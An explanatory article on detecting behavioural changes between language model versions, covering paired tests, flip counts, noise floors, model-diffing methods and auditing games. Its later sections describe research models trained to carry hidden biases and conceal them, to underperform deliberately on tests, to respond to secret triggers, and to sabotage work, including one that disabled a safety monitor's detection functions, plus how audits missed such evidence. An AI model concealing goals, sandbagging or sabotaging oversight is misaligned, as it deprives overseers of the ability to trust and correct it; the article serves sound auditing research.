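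The effect of the same data also varied widely between models. Averaged over the 13 bad datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since Ministral also became less capable and LoRA adapted only some of the Qwen model's components. But the other six models' scores also ranged from 0.079 to 0.306, with no clear relationship to size.

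### What a reviewer can do with the data

Reading the training data is most useful for finding behavior that random testing is likely to miss. A model can hardly learn to respond to a secret code, like the one that set off the talk of basketball, unless the code appears in the training examples, where a text search could find it. Reviewers can also use the data to decide which topics and formats to test first. If a model wrote some of the examples, reviewers should find out which model it was and whether it shares a base with the one being updated, because filtering the text may not remove the traits it passes on.

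Reading the training data is a poor substitute for testing the trained model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading language models could reliably spot the signals in the data that lead to unintended behaviour. It proposes a method that uses the dataset and the base model to predict such behaviour before training. A reviewer with the dataset, the base model and the exact training procedure could repeat the training to get the new weights, but she would still need to find out what they do.

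## How are two versions compared on the same test questions?

Since the weights and the training data show only part of what an update did, developers usually run both versions and compare their answers. In a paired test, both versions answer the same questions under the same settings, including prompt wording, maximum reply length and temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. The tester compares the versions question by question as well as by their total scores. She should also run the old version twice, because a model's answers can change even without an update.

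### Counting flips

Suppose the old version answers 800 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly and the new version answers 820. The totals don't show which answers changed, but a table of paired results does.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 |

The 60 questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips, and the 80 that changed from wrong to right are called positive flips. The new version is better overall, but a user who relied on the answers to those 60 questions would find it worse.

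The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

NFR = negative flips / questions the old version got right = 60 / 800 = 7.5%

Sheng and Lu (2026) use this definition in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) divide by all the questions instead, which gives 6%. The choice matters most when the old version answered few questions correctly. If it had answered only 200 correctly and the new version got 60 of those wrong, the rate would be 30% by the first definition and still 6% by the second.

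### Is the gain real?

The new version's 20 extra correct answers could be luck. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks this using only the questions whose result changed. If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be negative as positive, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (positive flips − negative flips) / √(positive flips + negative flips) = 20 / √140 ≈ 1.7

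A result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this gain is not significant. Two equally accurate versions would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time. If the proportions of flips stayed the same, the gain would become significant at around 1,350 questions.

A tester who ignored the pairing would get a z of only 1.1. The usual formula for two separate samples assumes that each version got its own random draw of easy and hard questions, but both versions answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question rather than the difference between total scores. For 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that the unpaired formula would typically require 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's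 test.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of the test, which detects only a loss of accuracy. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B after reducing the precision of some of its calculations. Accuracy had fallen by only 0.79 percentage points, but a result that extreme would occur by chance about once in 59,000 tests. They also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because unchanged results don't affect the statistic. This let them cut MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by almost half while keeping most of the flips.

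McNemar's test compares accuracy, so a non-significant result doesn't mean the versions behave alike. If an update corrected 300 wrong answers and made 300 right answers wrong, z would be zero.

### Changes in probability

Flips also miss any change that leaves the top answer in place. Testers can measure these changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities that the two versions give to answer y, the divergence for one question is

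D(p_old ‖ p_new) = Σ p_old(y) · ln( p_old(y) / p_new(y) )

where the sum is over all possible answers. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the old version gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new version gives them 60% and 40%. The answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.23. If the probabilities go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The order of the versions also matters, since swapping old and new in the first example gives a divergence of 0.31.

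For a written reply, the tester runs both versions on the same fixed text and adds up or averages the divergence between their probabilities at each token. Many companies don't provide these probabilities to customers, but an outside tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times.

### Running the old version against itself

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a comparison of two samples from the same model a null test. The difference should be close to zero, and any difference that remains is noise. Suppose that in the example above, a second run of the old version gets 35 questions wrong that the first run got right, and 35 right that the first run got wrong. More than half of the 60 negative flips could then have happened without an update.

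This noise is often large enough to matter. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, in which the same version's answers differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise completely. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests the server is handling. Such a difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

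Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave two models that choose from fixed lists of options the same 2,400 questions before and after restarting the server with identical settings. No answers changed with llama.cpp, a program for running models, but up to 22 (0.92%) changed with vLLM, another such program. Switching to a different program, processing questions in groups or using a different implementation of one calculation changed 6 to 16 answers.

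They then compared these figures with the effect of quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. Storing most weights in four bits changed between 84 and 139 answers, far more than any source of noise did. But the mildest eight-bit version of the smaller model changed only 21 answers, and restarting a four-bit version of that model had changed 20. A tester who saw about 20 changed answers could not tell whether the weights or the restart had caused them.

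KL divergence has a similar noise level. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on texts of 768 tokens with the same weights but different low-level programs for its arithmetic. The KL divergence between runs was about 0.2 per text. Repeating a run with the same programs gave bitwise identical results, so a tester who can keep the programs fixed can detect much smaller changes.

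### Regressions in updated models

Xie and colleagues took the idea of negative flips, items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, from research on image classifiers and applied it to language models. They tested BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Even when they fine-tuned the same model again and changed only the random seed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of the items were negative flips on the four tasks in their main comparison, while accuracy changed by less than one point. When they moved to a larger BERT model, accuracy on one task rose by 0.35 points, but 2.8% of the items were negative flips.

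The paper also reports two ways to reduce negative flips. Training the new version to match the old one's probabilities, with KL divergence as the penalty, cut them by an average of 31% when both versions used the same base model. Taking a majority vote of five new versions cut them by 56%, though running five models takes more compute.

With chatbots, the result of an update also depends on the user's prompt. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, label online comments as toxic or non-toxic using four prompts. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. In 55% of cases, the same update improved results with some prompts and worsened them with others on the same task. Between the March and June 2023 versions, accuracy on one dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the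 simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. Customers who used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" got such changes automatically. A paired test should therefore use the prompts that the tester's own users or software will send.

Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. When Ma and colleagues repeated each of these questions 20 times, the model gave the same label every time in 63.8% of cases, so uncertainty doesn't explain those errors. This means that Kübler and colleagues' suggestion to leave out questions that are unlikely to flip could hide the effects of retraining, though it may work for compression, which mostly disturbs close decisions.

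The regressions were also uneven. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of a dataset of GitHub discussions but accounted for 90% of the regressions. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases, because individual answers flip too often to investigate each one and a total score can hide a large drop in one group.

### Why compressed models keep their scores

Ideally, compression makes a model cheaper to run without changing its answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after six kinds of quantization on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Only the method that kept weights in eight bits and left activations in 16 caused very few flips.

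The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer on a four-option question can still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between a model's two most likely options. On MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the average margin for Llama 2 70B was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one four-bit method changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the correct ones.

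On a test with 600 right and 400 wrong answers, those rates would mean that 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change to another option. If the 53 landed at random on the other three options, about 18 would become correct. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third become correct, because the other options aren't equally likely. This brings the gains closer to the losses.

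Blagojevich and Sunderland found that gains and losses balanced even more closely on a larger test. After they compressed a 27-billion-weight model to about four bits per weight, it lost 436 correct answers and gained 430, so its score on 31,275 questions fell by only six.

Researchers disagree about how much such flips matter. Kübler and colleagues object that unchanged models also produce many flips, and that a drop of less than two points isn't necessarily negligible, since a proper test can show it to be real. Dutta and colleagues point out that compressed models with many flips also did worse in longer conversations, as judged by GPT-4. Noise is a good reason to subtract the flips found in a null test, but it doesn't explain results like the 436 lost answers, because restarts changed far fewer. The flip rate is the more relevant measure for a developer who wants a drop-in replacement,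 while one who wants a better model will care more about accuracy and accept some negative flips to get it.

### Asking each question ten times

Comparing two versions on a single answer per question can be misleading. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 95% to 55%, both versions may still answer correctly, while a question whose chance stays at 50% will switch between right and wrong half the time. For a test of 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about four percentage points for a paired comparison of single answers. Averaging repeated answers to each question reduces it to between one and two points.

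Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used repeated answers to look for changes on individual questions. He asked four models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, he calculated a reliable change index, which psychologists use to decide whether a patient has improved:

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

Here p is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and S is an estimate of the noise in the difference. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

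From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but accuracy changed reliably on 28% of the questions, improving on 306 and falling on 254. The newer model was better at physics, economics and psychology and worse at law. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points and results changed on 21% of the questions, though the 21% is less certain because the paper also gives counts that imply about 30%. Llama 3.1 was worse at physics. Zheng and colleagues found that Meta's code models also improved on some questions and got worse on others while the overall score barely changed.

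Cacioli used one value of S for all the questions in a pair, and that value is too small for questions where a model is unsure. A difference of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable, but a model with a steady 50% chance of being right would show a difference of at least two between two sets of ten answers about half the time. Some of the reported changes are therefore probably noise. Most of the Qwen changes are too large to be noise, since the median changed question gained or lost nine correct answers out of ten.

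For the Llama pair, Cacioli also ran each model once at a temperature of zero. The single runs showed 329 flips, a quarter of which did not count as reliable changes, and missed 42% of the reliable changes. He estimates that three answers per question would be enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

### Can a developer predict which answers will get worse?

A developer who could predict negative flips could send risky questions to a human or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's outputs and activations can be used to predict them. They used six pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen 2 and 2.5, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Llama 3 and 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 and v0.3, Gemma 1.1 and 2, and Llama 2 and 3. They treated the last pair separately because Llama 3 was much stronger than Llama 2. Each model answered each question once, at a temperature of zero.

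Some of the signals came from a single version. One was confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option or, for written answers, the average log-probability of the tokens. For multiple-choice questions, the signals also included the margin between the top two options and a measure of how widely the model spread its attention over the prompt.

Sheng and Lu used other signals to compare the two versions. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the KL divergence between the versions' option probabilities. For written answers, they calculated it token by token and also measured likelihood drift, the difference between the log-probabilities that the two versions give to the same reply. Finally, they calculated the cosine distance between the versions' final-layer activations, which was possible only when those layers had the same size.

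They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random negative flip above a random question that didn't flip, where 0.5 is chance. Because the new version's confidence is easy to obtain, they counted another signal as useful only if adding it raised the AUROC above that of confidence alone. The table gives the range over the five main pairs, for questions the old version got right.

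| Test | Questions | Negative flip rate | AUROC of new version's confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3,000 | 25% to 29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | not applicable |
| GPQA (science) | 448 | 29% to 47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | not applicable |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 3% to 24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5,000 | 5% to 55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
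| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 10% to 25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 10% to 14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 |

The highest flip rate came from Mistral on MATH. Version 0.3 failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved, although its overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

No signal worked best everywhere. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and was usually sufficient on school mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, likelihood drift and token-level KL divergence helped most often, though not for every update. Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence captures most of what matters when the answer is a single choice, but a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line. Combining several of the comparison signals rarely beat using the best one alone.

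The old version's low confidence predicted flips well only on some tests. The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, so the HumanEval questions that flipped were not simply the ones on which the old version had low confidence.

KL divergence between the option probabilities seemed to do best on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC close to 1 in some pairs. Sheng and Lu left this signal out of their main comparison because the result is nearly automatic. If the tester already knows that the old answer was right, any change of answer is a negative flip, and a large divergence usually means that the answer has changed.

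In normal use, nobody knows in advance which of the old version's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because the new version also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less, as with the Llama 3 update on MBPP, where it went from 0.74 to 0.72.

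They then simulated a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. It can repair negative flips, but it also loses some questions that only the new version gets right. They tried it in three cases:

| Update and test | Flips repaired using a comparison signal | Flips repaired using confidence | Change in accuracy with the comparison signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
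| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing questions at random would repair about 10%. Accuracy clearly improved only for Gemma, where the fallback repaired five of 17 flips, for a net gain of about three questions. The method is a proof of concept for now. Sheng and Lu picked the signal for each case after seeing the results, which a developer releasing a new version couldn't do. A fallback based on comparison signals also takes extra computation, since the old version has to process every request.

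### What a fixed test set misses

A test can include the right task and still miss a change because of how it scores the answers. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked successive versions of Claude to write a priority queue, a data structure that returns the most urgent item first, and put tests for it in the prompt. In Rust, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working code but left out all 28 tests. Opus 4.6 kept them all, a change that would be missed by scoring only whether the code works. In Python, with the tests inside the code's documentation, Claude Haiku 3 kept them, Haiku 3.5 removed them and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

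A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would record no flip between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but a team that relied on the tests would notice the difference. The evidence for the older Opus models is thin, because Jacopin ran each of them only once on the Rust task. Opus 4.5 may also leave out tests only in Rust, since it kept all 26 in a similar Python task. Opus 4.6 produced six different programs in ten runs at a temperature of zero, and all of them kept the tests.

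Averages and test settings can also hide changes. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of it that was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, even though two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, had clearly shifted. He then wrote new questions for these two behaviours. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, so a tester who used only this default setting would have passed most of these models. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share increased.

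The test cannot detect changes on inputs that nobody included, such as the secret code for Goel and colleagues' basketball model. The 3/n bound covers only the kinds of question in the test, so finding such changes takes a more open-ended search.

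## How are unexpected changes in behaviour found?

An open-ended comparison starts from the outputs instead of a fixed list of questions. The tester runs both versions on a wide range of text, and a program looks for patterns and proposes differences, such as "the new version uses more tables". The tester then has to check whether each proposed difference is real.

### From pairs of replies to a list of differences

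Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that use only the models' replies, so an outsider can apply them to a chatbot whose weights and probabilities are private. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and got one reply to each prompt from each model.

One method, which builds on earlier work by Dunlap and colleagues, uses language models to compare the replies in four steps:

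1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two replies and lists the differences, for example "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder. An embedding model then turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and a clustering program groups the descriptions that are close together.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as a single hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
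4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions refer to. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, the program discards the cluster.

Removing the names in step 2 puts "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" in the same cluster. Suppose a cluster about short answers contains 30 descriptions that refer to B and 10 that refer to A. B's share is 75%, so the hypothesis becomes "B gives shorter answers". If the split were 22 to 18, B's share would be 55% and the program would drop the cluster, since both models gave the shorter answer about equally often.

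### Reading the replies through a third model

In the other method, from Jiang and colleagues, a third model reads both sets of replies. Kempf and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the third model, with a sparse autoencoder attached to one of its layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent a model's activations using only a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as table formatting or risky advice.

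For each feature k, the program calculates

dₖ = (share of B's replies that activate k) − (share of A's replies that activate k)

If a feature for table formatting is active in 120 of B's 1,000 replies and 10 of A's, dₖ is 0.11. The program selects the features with the largest differences in either direction. Gemini then labels them using texts that do and don't activate them, and turns the labels into hypotheses. The features come from the reader's activations, so the tester doesn't need access to the internals of either model being compared.

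In the original method, the reader saw only the replies. Kempf and colleagues also showed the reader the prompts, because the meaning of a reply like "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

### Scoring the proposals

To score the hypotheses, the researchers collected replies to another 500 prompts. For each hypothesis and each pair of replies, a judge (again Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided which reply fitted the description better, or that neither did. The judge didn't know which model the hypothesis referred to, and the two replies came in random order. If the judge picks the predicted model c times and the other model w times in n pairs, then

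frequency = (c + w) / n

accuracy = c / (c + w)

Earlier work combined how often a hypothesis applies (frequency) and how often it is right when it does (accuracy) into one score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, but so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A reviewer looking for rare but serious faults needs to tell these apart.

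Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting it would be if true and for how abstract it was. Hypotheses about punctuation are at the low end of the abstraction scale, and those about reasoning style are at the high end. The table gives averages for the study's three pairs of models. Two of the pairs each consist of a model before and after fine-tuning, and the third consists of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

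| Measure | Language-model method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fine-tuned pairs | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini versions | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Interestingness, all pairs | 1.8 to 2.7 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Abstraction, all pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

The methods performed about equally well overall, though their descriptions differed. Both detected that the newer Gemini version, a preview release, used more tables. The language-model method's description was that it used tables "to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method's description referred to the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table's markup. A text search confirmed that the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with typeset equations had also risen, from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change.

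One of the fine-tuned models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The clearest such hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the language-model method detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

### A difference that neither method found

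The other fine-tuned model, a version of Gemma 2 9B, had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this. They instead found shorter and more repetitive replies, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model did assume a female user when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. But another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring out this assumption. The researchers sampled 200 replies to each of those 57 from both versions, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. They got the same result with 513 more carefully chosen prompts. No analysis could have found the change in these replies because they hardly differed in this respect, so the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of method.

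The researchers also looked for the tokens where the two Gemini versions' predictions differed most, measured by KL divergence, and sampled 20 continuations from each version at those points. They mostly found differences in formatting, such as headings in one version where the other used bold text.

### Diff Mining

Comparing a model's logits before and after fine-tuning shows how its scores changed for every token, including the ones it didn't choose, which its replies leave out. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use these scores to find out what a fine-tuned model learned, without needing a prompt that brings out the behaviour.

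They run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same ordinary web text. At each position, with x as the text so far, they subtract the base model's logit for every possible next token v from the fine-tuned model's:

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_new,v(x) − ℓ_old,v(x)

They note the K tokens with the largest Δ at that position, and then count how often each token makes this list:

s(v) = number of positions x where v is among the K largest Δᵥ(x)

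The output is the tokens with the highest counts. Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of five tokens, three positions and K = 2. The two largest values in each row are in bold.

| Text so far | cake | oven | law | river | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train to Leeds" | **1.2** | **0.9** | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| "Parliament voted to" | **0.8** | 0.2 | **1.0** | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| "Rain fell on the" | **1.1** | **0.7** | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
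| Count s(v) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The method would report "cake" and "oven", which suggests that the fine-tuning was about baking. Neither model would normally continue any of these texts with "cake". If the probability of "cake" was one in a million, raising its logit by 1.2 makes it about three in a million, provided the other logits hardly change. A tester reading the replies would almost certainly miss the change.

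Real runs show the same pattern. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of about 1,000 texts and a K of 100. With these settings, they examined a small Qwen model fine-tuned on documents with false facts about baking cakes. The logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. The logit for "Applied", which has no obvious connection to cakes, also rose at 20,179 positions, but by only 0.67 on average. A rise alone therefore means little, so the method counts only the largest rises.

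The method can also detect some things that aren't apparent in the training data. In one test, the model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone, through subliminal learning. Its most frequently raised tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". In a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek R1, the most frequently raised tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

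### Separating several changes

A single list mixes everything that an update taught the model. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the differences into a table M with one row per position and one column per token. They keep the K largest positive values in each row and set the rest to zero. They then look for two smaller tables, W and H, without negative entries, such that

M ≈ WH

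Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. In the example above, "cake" and "oven" rise together in the first and third rows, so with two topics, one would contain "cake" and "oven", and the other would contain "law" with some "cake".

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. They asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words but also "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings in the training documents. A topic can therefore reflect the format of the training data instead of its subject. The researchers chose the number of topics, and an auditor who doesn't know how many things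 the model learned from an update would have to try several numbers.

### How well Diff Mining works

Models that have learned only one subject are unrealistically easy to diagnose. Kocher and colleagues therefore trained versions of the cake model with increasing amounts of ordinary text mixed in, up to twice as much as the cake documents. They compared Diff Mining with Activation Difference Lens, a method that works from internal activations. For each version, a language model judged how many of the reported tokens were related to the fine-tuning. An agent built on GPT-5 also used the tokens, and asked both models some questions, to guess the subject of the fine-tuning.

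Diff Mining gave more relevant tokens and better guesses at every mixture. This is good evidence that it works on diluted data, but the test covered only one subject and one small model with 1.7 billion weights. Adding ordinary text sometimes raised the scores of pornographic words unrelated to the cake documents.

A harder test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 52 planted biases. Training had taught it false claims about reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning), for instance that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. One pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" for the recipe claim and "Kotlin" for a claim about that programming language.

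The choice of text affected which biases appeared. With multilingual text, the list contained many colour words, which match a claim that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. With school mathematics problems, the word "odds" appeared, which matches a claim about how to write probabilities.

The researchers counted these successes by matching tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without that list would see "iron", "population" and "decimal" alongside "for", "with" and the digits 0 to 5. She might guess that the model had learned something about chemistry, but she would have to question the model to find out that it had learned to favour answers that give an element's atomic number in brackets.

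Diff Mining needs access to both versions' token scores, while some other methods only read replies. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's score at a given position, which doesn't change the ranking. But many services return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and the two versions' lists may barely overlap. The versions must also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because otherwise there is no matching score to subtract. Fine-tuning usually keeps the tokenizer, but this requirement rules out many comparisons between models from different families.

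### Amplifying the difference

Testers can also use the logits to make a rare behaviour common enough to observe. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* proposes this as a way for developers to find unwanted behaviour before users do. The usual formula is

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_new + α(ℓ_new − ℓ_old)

and the tester generates replies from the amplified logits. Suppose the new version's logit for the first word of a harmful reply is 10 below that of the normal first word, so the model picks the harmful one about once in 22,000 tries. In the old version the gap was 14. The update narrowed it by 4, so with α = 2 the gap becomes −10 + 2 × 4 = −2. The harmful word now has a probability of about 12%, and a tester would probably see it within 20 samples.

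The formula also exaggerates every accidental difference between the versions. Kocher and colleagues point out that the text becomes incoherent when α is too high, and that a very unlikely behaviour may need an α above that limit. Diff Mining avoids this incoherence because it generates no text, but it returns only words, whereas amplification can produce a whole example of the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons of a model with its base fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors want. One of the two methods it proposes also amplifies logit differences.

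### Can investigators find a planted behaviour?

Accuracy and frequency describe only the differences that a method proposes. To measure what it misses, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. The investigators usually have only the altered model, as in the Clarity team's auditing game.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned the 52 biases and how to hide its aim of exploiting them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the aim. Taylor and colleagues later ran an exercise with five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. Investigators had to work out which models did this and on which tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly.

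People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with a language-model agent, which can start again without that knowledge. In the game from Marks and colleagues, a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven out of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

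*AuditBench* tests such agents on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, invented citations and a slight preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing, which gave 56 models. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

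Ordinary chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful addition was a tool in which another model writes varied openings and the target continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised the rate to 58.0%. A similar tool, which has the target write the user's side of the conversation, reached 53.2%. This second tool was particularly good at exposing a model that gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. When the model wrote users' messages, the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how the model treated people from other companies.

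The same text-completion technique made no difference when the investigator had to write the openings itself, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. The investigator also misinterpreted some evidence. Some models became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and this was clear in summaries of test conversations, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools.

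The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble.

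### Evidence lost in an average

An automated search can find the evidence and still fail to report it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each of these three models and each of two harmless ones. A researcher who didn't know which was which then had two hours to examine the results.

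He identified all five correctly. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but its summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. In one conversation, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead made the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

Suppose 10 of 2,100 conversations contain blatant sabotage, and each scores 9 points higher than it would otherwise. The average rises by only 0.04 points. The harmless models in this exercise misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, and that extra misbehaviour hid such small increases. Treutlein and colleagues think the averages would have been enough to reveal the sabotage if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores. This was easier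 because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

### Testing proposals on fresh prompts

*AuditBench* counts a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones as a success. A reviewer of a real update can't look up which guesses are correct, so she has to test all ten. She needs new prompts for this, because the replies that suggested a guess will nearly always seem to support it.

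If a cluster contains 20 descriptions and chance alone decides which model each one refers to, one of the models will still account for at least 65% of them about a quarter of the time. That share is enough to pass the filter in the language-model method. Counting the same replies again would give the same imbalance, but new prompts would give a roughly even split between the two models.

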